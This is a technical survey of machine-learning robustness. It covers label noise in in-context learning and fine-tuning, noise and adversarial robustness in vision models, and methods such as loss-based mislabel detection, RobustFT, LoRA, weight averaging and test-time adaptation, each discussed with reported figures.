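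A model's confidence can also change when its accuracy doesn't. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the probability that models gave to the correct label. On film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-probability for the largest Llama 2 model by 0.51, which means the typical probability fell by about 40%. The effect grew with the number of examples and was larger in bigger models, which helps explain why Min and colleagues saw so little of it.

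Kossen and colleagues also asked models to identify which of two researchers had written a private message. The messages could not have been in the pre-training data, yet the models did better than chance, so they must have learned from the labels in the prompt.

Reversed labels show most clearly that some models had been ignoring the labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that reversing the labels barely affected small models. But the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Small models also lost much more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced the class names. They had seemed robust to reversed labels because they relied on what they already knew. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also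 found that reversed labels affected larger models more.

Fine-tuning matters as well as size. Google's PaLM fell to 31% accuracy with reversed labels, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below 50%. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels on 51.6% of IMDB film reviews. That is close to chance, so these models neither kept the usual meaning of the labels nor learned the reversed one.

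A model can also combine its prior knowledge with the labels. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) describes this as a sum. Each option starts with a score based on the model's answer without examples. Each example then adds to the score of the option it is labeled with, and examples more similar to the query add more. Suppose the correct option starts 1.5 ahead of all others, and three similar examples each add 1. With correct labels, it ends 4.5 ahead. If two of the labels wrongly name the same rival, the lead shrinks to 0.5. If they name two different rivals, it shrinks to 1.5. Without the head start, the model would answer wrongly when both wrong labels name the same rival, and the options would tie when they name different ones.

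The measured losses fit this account. When 30% of the labels in the pool of examples were wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points if the errors were spread evenly over the classes and by 7.0 points if the wrong labels named classes similar to the correct ones. In the second case, prompts with examples were no longer detectably better than prompts without them. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on one dataset and 19.3 points on another.

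The harm from wrong labels also depends on how the user picks the examples. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that correct labels were crucial when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the query. In the regression example above, the wrong pair also did more harm when it was close to the query.

Prior knowledge helps least when the rule exists only in the prompt. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested models on such tasks. A single example following a wrong rule greatly reduced performance, even though the models' middle layers encoded the correct rule as well as the wrong one. The models settled on an answer only in the late layers. Switching off a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, improved performance by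 more than 10%.

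## Whether robustness to shifts, random noise and attacks goes together

Distribution shifts, random noise and deliberate attacks are different kinds of change, and a method that makes a model more robust to one can do nothing for another or make the model less robust to it. Good results on new hospitals or new writers therefore don't show that a model will also handle grainy pictures or attacks.

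| | Data robustness | Noise robustness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The test distribution, or the labels or inputs in training | A trained model's inputs | A trained model's inputs |
| Who or what chooses the change | Circumstances, such as a new hospital or a careless annotator | Chance | An attacker who wants the model to fail |
| Average or worst case | Average over the new data, sometimes over its worst group | Average over random changes | Worst allowed change to each input |
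| Typical test | Drawings for a model trained on photographs | Gaussian noise on test images | A search for harmful changes within a size limit |
| Typical remedy | More varied training data, corrected labels | Noise in the training images | Training on attacked images |

### Gaussian noise in 1,174 vision models

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pre-trained vision models on ImageNet photographs with and without Gaussian noise. They ranked the models by accuracy on each set and looked for designs that ranked higher with noise than without it. They recommend larger patches, smaller input images, average pooling instead of max pooling, and supervised Vision Transformers instead of CLIP models.

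The argument for larger patches is that averaging over $k\times k$ pixels divides the noise variance by $k^2$. The theorem assumes that the model's first layer smooths out fine detail. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption on two standard smoothing filters, but a trained Transformer may have learned different filters.

Their ranking also favours models that start low, because these have more places to climb. Among three otherwise similar Transformers with patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, the 32-pixel model rose 327 places and the 8-pixel model rose 27. But the 32-pixel model lost the most accuracy, 15.4 points against 12.3, and scored only 65.3% on noisy images, while the 8-pixel model scored 73.5%.

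The evidence that smaller images help with noise is better. The paper lists twelve pairs of Vision Transformers that differ in image size. The version with larger images was more accurate on clean photographs in all twelve pairs, but less accurate on noisy ones in nine, usually by less than three points.

CLIP models did well on natural shifts, but mostly fell in the ranking under noise. Four medium-sized CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet fell by 74 to 158 places, while four supervised models of the same design rose by 65 to 375. The CLIP models did not always have lower scores, though, with 67% to 71% under noise compared with 61% to 75% for the supervised models.

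Kim and colleagues trace much of CLIP's weakness to a step before the network. Software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour value and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, CLIP divides by about 0.27, and many supervised Vision Transformers divide by 0.5. The smaller divisor makes the noise up to 1.91 times as large when it enters the network. For an image $x$ and added noise $\eta$, the change in the output of the whole model $F$ is at most

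$$\lVert F(x+\eta)-F(x)\rVert\le\frac{L}{\sigma_{\min}}\lVert\eta\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest divisor and $L$ limits how strongly the network reacts to its normalised input. This is only an upper bound, and comparing CLIP with a supervised model in this way assumes that both have the same $L$. The smaller divisor also magnifies the picture itself, so the noise does not grow relative to the picture.

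Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning models with each set of constants on photographs of pets. The table gives accuracy under noise for four of these models.

| Pre-training | CLIP's constants | Mean and divisor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on LAION images | 54.0% | 75.6% |
| OpenAI's original CLIP | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| Supervised on ImageNet-21k | 91.9% | 92.6% |

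Changing the constants improved all six CLIP models in this test by 6.5 to 21.6 points. It hardly affected the supervised models, which remained well ahead. The constants therefore explain much of the weakness of some CLIP models, but something in CLIP's pre-training must also make these models more sensitive to the constants.

### What noise stability measures

Noise can also help describe how complicated a model's function is. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, define the noise stability of a function $f$ as

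$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)],\qquad Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z.$$

$X$ and $Z$ are independent lists of standard Gaussian numbers, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the noisy input $Y$ matches $X$. The stability of $f$ is $\rho$ if $f$ returns its first input, and $\rho^{10}$ if it multiplies ten inputs together. At $\rho=0.9$, these are 0.9 and about 0.35. The product is less stable because noise in any of the ten inputs changes it.

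More generally, any such function can be written as a sum of polynomial terms, and a term of degree $k$ adds its squared weight times $\rho^k$ to the stability. High stability therefore means low-degree terms dominate. If the stability is at least $1-\delta$ times the total squared weight, terms of degree $T$ or higher account for at most $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$ of that total. With $\rho=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and $T=15$, their share is at most 6.3%.

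This measure describes the function more than its performance on new data, because its definition uses neither correct labels nor a second dataset. When Peters and colleagues flipped bits in the training inputs, the best rule for the noisy four-bit majority was more stable than the true function, even though it was wrong on clean inputs.

Haris and colleagues prove their theorems about attention for Gaussian inputs, a single layer without some standard components, and vectors whose dimension grows without limit. In the simplest case, the output's stability is proportional to $\rho$.

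In one set of experiments, Transformers learned faster when trained with an extra reward for giving similar outputs on clean and randomly altered inputs. On a modular addition task, the number of training steps needed fell from about 4,500 to 3,300. On Wikipedia text, the model reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. Each step needs an additional pass through the model, so the saving in computation is smaller. These results do not show whether more stable models cope better with a new topic or dialect.

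### Transformers and convolutional networks under attack

Studies disagree about whether Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues compared the Transformer DeiT-S with ResNet-50, each with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training means training a model on images that are altered, as training proceeds, to increase its loss. The table gives each model's accuracy under the same suite of attacks. The limit is the most an attack may change any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

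| Training | Limit | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.26 | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 4 | 35.5% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial, with GELU in both networks | 4 | 35.5% | 35.5% |

DeiT-S already uses GELU, a smooth function, inside its layers. ResNet-50 normally uses a function with a sharp corner, which weakens adversarial training, and replacing it with GELU removed the Transformer's lead. The training recipes still differed in other ways, because ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the Transformer's optimiser and became unstable with the Transformer's strong augmentation. The two networks therefore tied when each had a suitable recipe. Adversarial training also lowered both networks' accuracy on clean images by about ten points.

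Tang and colleagues ranked Transformers higher in RobustART, but they compared models after ordinary training, without any defence, and based the ranking on weak attacks. At an attack limit of 0.5, the Transformer ViT-B/16 resisted every attack in their set on 22.3% of images. At a limit of 2, it did so on fewer than 0.1%, which left almost no resistance to compare.

Bai and colleagues also found the Transformer more robust after ordinary training when the attacks were very weak. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Undefended Transformers have a small advantage, and a convolutional network can match them after adversarial training. Even the small advantage depends on the attack, since Tang and colleagues found Vision Transformers more robust than ResNets to a strong combination of attacks but less robust to a simple one-step attack.

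Bai and colleagues also tried attacks that paste textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of the Transformer's augmentations, one of which pastes pieces of one image into another, raised its accuracy to 52.4%. The same two augmentations barely helped with the noise, blur and other corruptions in ImageNet-C, where its error fell from 56.9 to 56.3.

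### Gains that carry over

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural shifts only weakly at best. Training on more diverse data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts.

Later results mostly agree. Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with a good Transformer recipe on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The share of weak attacks it resisted rose from 18.7% to 75.8%. This robustness carried over to the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, where its score rose from 41.5 to 48.5 (higher is better). It did not carry over to the natural shift in ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs, where accuracy went from 6.5% to 6.6%.

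In Bai and colleagues' augmentation experiments, the size of the gain on synthetic corruptions also did not predict the gain on natural images. Two pairs of augmentations each raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 3.3% to 6.3%. One pair also cut the ImageNet-C error by 4.6 points, while the other, which helped against patches, cut it by only 0.6. However, ImageNet-A is an unusually severe test for ResNet-50 because of how its images were selected.

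The effect of adversarial training on robustness to corruptions also depends on the network. When Tang and colleagues trained only on attacked images, ViT-B/16 did slightly better on ImageNet-C, but its clean accuracy fell from 66.6% to 60.1%. ResNet-50 did worse on ImageNet-C, and its clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8%.

Pre-training on ImageNet-21k improved results on all four of RobustART's natural-noise datasets but lowered resistance to attacks. Data augmentation usually did the same. A developer who chooses a training method by its ImageNet-C score may therefore make the model easier to attack.

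### Whether more training data helps against attacks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered. Ten times as much training data was associated with a rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the reduction associated with more data adds up to about 13 points.

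Even this modest effect may not come from the amount of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59). The kind of data also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Some models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate.

The study's "attacks" also differ from those of Bai and colleagues. They include the corruptions of ImageNet-C, the drawings and toys of ImageNet-R, random changes and geometric masks, and none uses the model's internal calculations to find the changes most likely to cause errors. The results are therefore better evidence about data robustness than about worst-case robustness.

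Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on worst-case attacks on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy under attack rose with both model size and the amount of synthetic training data. Accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. Those models had adversarial training. RobustART's models, which had none, became easier to attack when they were pre-trained on more images, so extra data may help mainly when developers combine it with a defence.

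A defence can also be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images covered by coloured geometric masks. The fine-tuned model was robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

### When attacked training images help under a shift

Adversarial training can also change which features a model relies on. A model learning to tell water birds from land birds can use the background as a shortcut if most of the water birds in its training photographs appear in front of water. This shortcut fails when the test photographs mix birds and backgrounds evenly.

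Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse this problem for a linear classifier separating two classes with Gaussian features. They simplify adversarial training to two stages, in which one classifier learns from clean data and then a second learns from data altered to mislead the first.

A rough calculation shows why the outcome varies. Let the bird's shape have strength $\mu_1$ and the background strength $\mu_2$, and let the background match the bird in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training images. The average evidence for the correct class is $\mu_1$ from the shape and $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ from the background. An attack that can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both amounts. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.5$.

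| Matching backgrounds | Shape strength | Background strength | Background evidence ÷ shape evidence, clean | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The attack removes a larger share of the weaker evidence. When only 70% of the backgrounds match, the background is the weaker evidence, so the second classifier relies on it less. When 95% match and the background is easier to recognise than the bird, the attack makes the background evidence relatively stronger. If the bird is easier to recognise, training on attacked images helps even when 95% match.

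Wang and colleagues reach the same three conclusions with a fuller analysis of the classifier's accuracy. The benefit appears when the attacker has a separate limit on the change to each feature, but earlier work that they build on found that adversarial training made models less robust to shifts when the attacker had one limit on the total change. In their own experiments, which use synthetic Gaussian data, standard adversarial training, with new attacks at every step, followed the same pattern as the two-stage version.

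## Ways of reducing the damage

Developers can deal with wrong labels by cleaning the dataset before the final training run or by limiting what the model learns from the errors. They can deal with shifted inputs by changing the training data, the finished weights or the model's behaviour at test time.

### Finding wrong labels by their loss

Tänzer and colleagues used BERT's high loss on wrong labels during the settling phase to build a detector:

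1. Fine-tune the model for a few epochs and stop before it memorises the errors.
2. Record the loss on every training example.
3. Split the losses into two groups with k-means, which puts each loss in the group with the nearer average.
4. Treat the high-loss group as mislabelled.

The detector requires neither the noise rate nor any clean labels, and its F1 score always exceeded 90% on random errors. However, it uses k-means, which produces two groups even when every label is correct, so on a clean dataset it would flag the hardest examples.

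How well the loss identifies wrong labels also depends on when it is measured. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* trained a Vision Transformer on the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10. After two epochs, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.980. The AUROC had fallen to 0.757 after 40 epochs, when the model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels.

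This method fails on systematic errors, no matter how early training stops. Suppose a share $s$ of all texts of one kind carry the same wrong label, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the correctly labelled ones. A model that fits these labels gives the wrong label a probability of $s$ and the right one $1-s$, so the losses are $-\ln s$ and $-\ln(1-s)$. At $s=0.1$, the wrong labels have a clearly higher loss, 2.30 compared with 0.11. At $s=0.5$, both losses are 0.69. At $s=0.7$, the wrong labels have the lower loss, so the method keeps them and removes the correct ones. Keyword rules, like those used to create the Hausa news labels, produce errors of this kind.

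### Using gradients after the model has fitted the errors

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* proposes a check for models that have already memorised their wrong labels. An example's gradient $g$ describes how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. The check keeps only the relative sizes of its entries:

$$a=\frac{|g|}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

As a model fits an example's label, the example's whole gradient shrinks, and the division cancels that shrinkage. A cat labelled "dog" therefore still has a gradient pattern unlike the average dog's, even after the model has fitted the wrong label. The check finds the other class whose average pattern is most similar to the example's, recomputes the gradient with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the old one.

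The table gives average results for a small Vision Transformer on 11 sets of noisy image labels. In each case, the researchers removed some examples and retrained the model.

| Examples removed | Share that were really mislabelled | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.3% |
| Highest loss in the final model | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Flagged by confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |
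| Flagged by the gradient check | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Confident learning trains four extra models, each on three quarters of the data, and looks for labels that disagree with predictions on the remaining quarter. This takes about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, while the gradient check takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images. On clean labels, the gradient check removed at most 1.2% of the examples, and retraining changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

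The comparison lacks an early-stopping baseline, though. The original models trained well past their best test accuracy, so stopping early might produce part of the same gain. The loss after two epochs also found wrong labels slightly better than the gradient check at the end of training, with an AUROC of 0.980 against 0.965 on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels. The gradient check is therefore most useful to someone who has a finished model and its training data but no early checkpoint.

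Wrong labels are still hard to find when the classes are easily confused. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, the check found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between related ones, such as two kinds of tree. It also did much worse on text. With RoBERTa, it found only about 2% of the human labeling errors in news data.

Better features can help with detection as well as accuracy. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) found that pre-training on the same noisy dataset, without using its labels, improved both.

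### Relabelling with a language model

Removing an example also discards its input, which may still be useful. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, instead used a language model to correct its own fine-tuning data:

1. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after rounds of reasoning and self-criticism.
2. If both answers agree with the label, the example counts as clean.
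3. For each remaining question, the model gets a few similar clean examples in its prompt and answers again.
4. A reviewing step combines this answer with the reasoned one to produce a new label.
5. The model is fine-tuned on the clean examples and on the half of the relabelled ones that had the most confident answers.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B when 30% or 70% of the training answers were wrong. ARC contains science questions, PubMedQA contains biomedical questions, and DROP contains reading comprehension questions that often involve numbers. In FPB, the task is to classify financial news by sentiment.

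| Test | No fine-tuning | Plain, 30% wrong | RobustFT, 30% wrong | Plain, 70% wrong | RobustFT, 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 67.6 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 | 84.9 | 47.5 | 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 32.8 | 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 34.9 | 76.2 |

RobustFT beats plain fine-tuning by a wide margin, but the model without fine-tuning is harder to beat. RobustFT scored 2 to 9 points above that model when 30% of the training answers were wrong, and 1 to 3 points above it when 70% were. The smallest gain is doubtful, because a second table in the paper gives RobustFT's FPB score at 70% wrong answers as 73.2, which is below the score without fine-tuning. Training on the model's own answers scored 82.8% on FPB, better than RobustFT when at least half of the given answers were wrong.

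The agreement check and the confidence filter contributed most to accuracy. On MMLU with 30% wrong answers, removing the check lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 65.3%, and removing the filter lowered it to 65.7%. Removing the reviewing step lowered it only to 68.0%.

RobustFT does not need clean labels or a known noise rate, but it needs several model answers for every doubtful example. It will accept a wrong label if the model makes the same mistake, and it may replace a correct label on a question that the model cannot answer. Luo and colleagues do not include a model fine-tuned on fully correct answers, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, the method loses on clean data.

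### Stopping early and changing the loss

Early stopping is the simplest remedy during training. It nearly doubled BERT's accuracy on AG-News with 70% symmetric label noise, and four methods more elaborate than early stopping rarely did better in the same tests.

Training has to stop earlier when more of the labels are wrong. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) analyses a simplified form of LoRA, which trains a small update to each weight matrix. In this simplified form, the time before the model starts to fit wrong labels is proportional to $\ln(1/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate, so raising the noise rate from 10% to 40% shortens this time by 60%. Choosing when to stop requires a validation set, which can contain random errors but not the same systematic errors as the training set. Stopping early can also reduce accuracy on rare classes, which BERT learns slowly.

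Loss correction uses the noise transition matrix. Suppose annotators mark 10% of negative reviews as positive and 30% of positive reviews as negative. If the model gives a review a probability $p$ of being positive, the probability that its label is "positive" is

$$\tilde p=0.7\,p+0.1\,(1-p)=0.1+0.6\,p.$$

Training then compares $\tilde p$, not $p$, with the observed labels. In a group of reviews where 60% are truly positive, only 46% are labeled positive. Ordinary training would learn $p=0.46$ and predict "negative", while the corrected loss leads to $p=0.6$ and the correct prediction, "positive".

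The correction works well only if the matrix is accurate. If the developer swaps the two error rates, the formula becomes $0.3+0.6p$, and the same labels give $p=0.27$. Estimating the rates usually takes a sample with trusted labels. One matrix also cannot describe errors that depend on the individual input. The correction does not prevent memorisation, because the model can still lower its loss on a mislabelled positive review by moving $p$ to 0. On AG-News, the correction clearly improved BERT in only one case, and that gain required the true matrix.

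Robust losses don't require a matrix. They reduce the influence of labels that the model finds improbable. Generalised cross-entropy, one of the methods that *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* lists, replaces the usual loss $-\ln p_y$ with

$$L_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the given label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Near $q=0$, this is the usual loss. In general, the pull of each label on the model is $p_y^q$ times its usual strength. With $q=0.7$, a label with a probability of 0.05 keeps 12% of its usual pull, and one with a probability of 0.9 keeps 93%.

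At $q=1$, the loss is $1-p_y$, which symmetric noise cannot mislead on average. Over all $K$ classes, the values of $1-p_j$ always add up to $K-1$, so the expected loss under noise at rate $\eta$ is

$$\left(1-\frac{K\eta}{K-1}\right)(1-p_y)+\eta,$$

where $y$ is now the true class. Below the noise limit of $(K-1)/K$, the best prediction is the same as without noise. The cost is slower learning, because correct labels on hard or rare examples also start with low probabilities. Confusable labels are a problem as well, since the model may give them a high probability and therefore nearly their full pull.

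### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns an update

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has size $d\times r$, $A$ has size $r\times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. The update has only $r(d+k-r)$ degrees of freedom. For a 768 by 768 matrix and $r=4$, that is 6,128, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. Steele argues that with more training examples than degrees of freedom, some sets of labels are impossible to fit. The bound applies to a single matrix, while the experiments on text adapt two in every layer. It also doesn't show that the errors in a real dataset are among the labels that are impossible to fit.

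Steele's formula for the best rank is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and a larger $\alpha$ means that a low-rank update can capture the task more easily. Steele concludes that developers should use a lower rank when they suspect noise. But for $\alpha=1$, raising the noise rate from 0 to 40% lowers the best rank by only 11%, from 8 to about 7, for example.

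Steele also trains two updates, of ranks 4 and 16, and flags examples that the rank-16 update fits much better than the rank-4 one. With 30% symmetric noise, this detector had an F1 score of 91.1% on AG-News, 79.6% on IMDB and 64.9% on CIFAR-10. Precision and recall on AG-News were both 91.1%, so the detector flagged about as many texts as were mislabeled. This suggests that its threshold relied on the true noise rate, which a user would have to estimate.

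The detector did not make the final model more accurate. On AG-News, Steele's method and ordinary LoRA training both reached 91.5% accuracy. Label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities less extreme, reached 91.7%. DeLoRA and DivideMix, two methods designed for noisy labels, reached 90.3% and 89.0%, but Steele tuned them only lightly.

It is less clear whether LoRA itself protects against noise, because Steele did not compare it with full fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 result by Yeachan Kim and colleagues that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust at noise rates of 20% to 60%. In its own test, with 40% of sentiment labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. LoRA saves memory, but this evidence does not justify using it in place of early stopping.

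### Training on altered inputs

Data augmentation methods include Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, and AugMix, which applies varied chains of simple changes. The developer has to choose changes that leave the correct label intact. Altering colours, for example, would create wrong labels in a dataset of ripe and unripe tomatoes.

*ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two Vision Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, one of which used AugReg, a recipe of augmentation and regularisation. The AugReg model was more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (84.5% against 81.8%), ImageNet-C (66.5% against 58.3%) and ImageNet-A (43.2% against 32.0%), so augmentation need not lower clean accuracy. However, AugReg includes brightness and contrast changes like those in ImageNet-C, and its regularisation may account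 for part of the gains.

When developers know the type of damage in advance, they can train for it directly. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, start with two copies of a pre-trained Vision Transformer. A fixed "teacher" processes clean images, and a "student" processes distorted versions of them. Training moves the student's final vectors towards the teacher's, with the loss

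$$L=L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{patch}}+50\,L_{\text{attention}}.$$

The three terms compare the vector for the whole image, the vectors for the patches, and the attention weights. This stage uses no class labels. The student is then fine-tuned on labelled distorted images. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes under the same distortion as in training.

| Distortion | Fine-tuning only | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
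|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Strong blur | 80.1% | 83.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from matching the vector for the whole image, since the other two terms together added less than one point. The method requires clean images for the teacher and a separate student for each distortion. Alexis and colleagues do not report the students' accuracy on clean images.

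Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, 2026) trained the language model RoBERTa so that each layer's output had a lower average loss than the previous layer's. As they added more random noise to the token vectors of film reviews, this model's accuracy fell more slowly than an ordinarily trained model's, and it was no less accurate on the original distribution. This is mainly evidence of robustness to noise, though they also tested random changes to the text itself.

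### Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can erase robustness that a model gained in pre-training. WiSE-FT counters this by mixing the original weights with the fine-tuned ones:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

WiSE-FT produces a single model, so it runs at the same speed as the original. A related method, model soup, averages the weights of several models. Neither method requires examples from the shifted distribution, although choosing the best $\alpha$ for WiSE-FT requires validation data.

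Hwang and colleagues tested these methods on eight datasets related to ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They took models already fine-tuned on ImageNet, fine-tuned them further on one of the eight datasets, and tested them on the other seven. They repeated this for every dataset. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points, for a medium-sized Vision Transformer. The first two columns are for models trained with AugReg.

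| Method | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Pre-trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| New final layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the first model on the renditions in ImageNet-R raised its accuracy on sketches from 28.0% to 46.7% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 79.2% to 69.8%. WiSE-FT, which uses averaging, scored 44.7% on sketches and 79.1% on photographs. Its accuracy on sketches was two points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but it lost almost no accuracy on photographs.

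The model pre-trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion web images, averaged about 60% accuracy on the shifted sets before fine-tuning and little more than 20% afterwards. The ImageNet model started with much lower accuracy but ended with much higher accuracy than the LAION-2B model. A larger pre-training set therefore did not guarantee a more robust fine-tuned model.

The size of the fine-tuning set seems to matter most. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION model on small subsets of ImageNet, its accuracy fell on ordinary and shifted images alike, and changing the learning rate or training time did not prevent this. The size of the pre-training set is a weaker explanation. In another test, models pre-trained on 400 million and two billion LAION images lost similar amounts of accuracy. The first fell from 50.2% to 19.0%, and the second from 53.5% to 16.1%.

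When a web-trained model was fine-tuned on a small dataset, replacing only the final layer was the safest choice, although it tended to lower accuracy on the fine-tuning task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 fine-tuning set-ups and found that convolutional networks pre-trained with labels on large datasets often did best, so large pre-training sets can still help. However, the study tested small disturbances to the input rather than new styles or sources of images.

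### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. The simplest version works on convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages stored during training. When the new images are foggy, for example, this version replaces the stored averages with ones computed from those images. Most Transformers cannot use it because they have layer normalisation, which computes new averages for every token and stores none.

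Another version does work on Transformers. It changes a few weights to make the predictions more confident, by minimising the entropy

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

Adapting a model by lowering the entropy of its predictions can reinforce mistakes. Suppose a foggy picture of a ship gets a probability of 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "ship". Changing these to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33 but makes the model more certain of the wrong answer. A model that answers "bird" with complete certainty for every image has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Adaptation can therefore collapse to one class, especially when many of the early predictions are wrong or the images arrive in long runs of a single class. Confidence rises during such a collapse, so it cannot be used to detect the problem.

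Even successful adaptation can lower accuracy on the original distribution unless the developer restores the old weights afterwards. Changing the attention temperature leaves the weights unchanged, but the best temperature depends on the shift. A few labeled examples from the new distribution are a safer guide, and ten per class were enough to improve the detectors of AI-written text.
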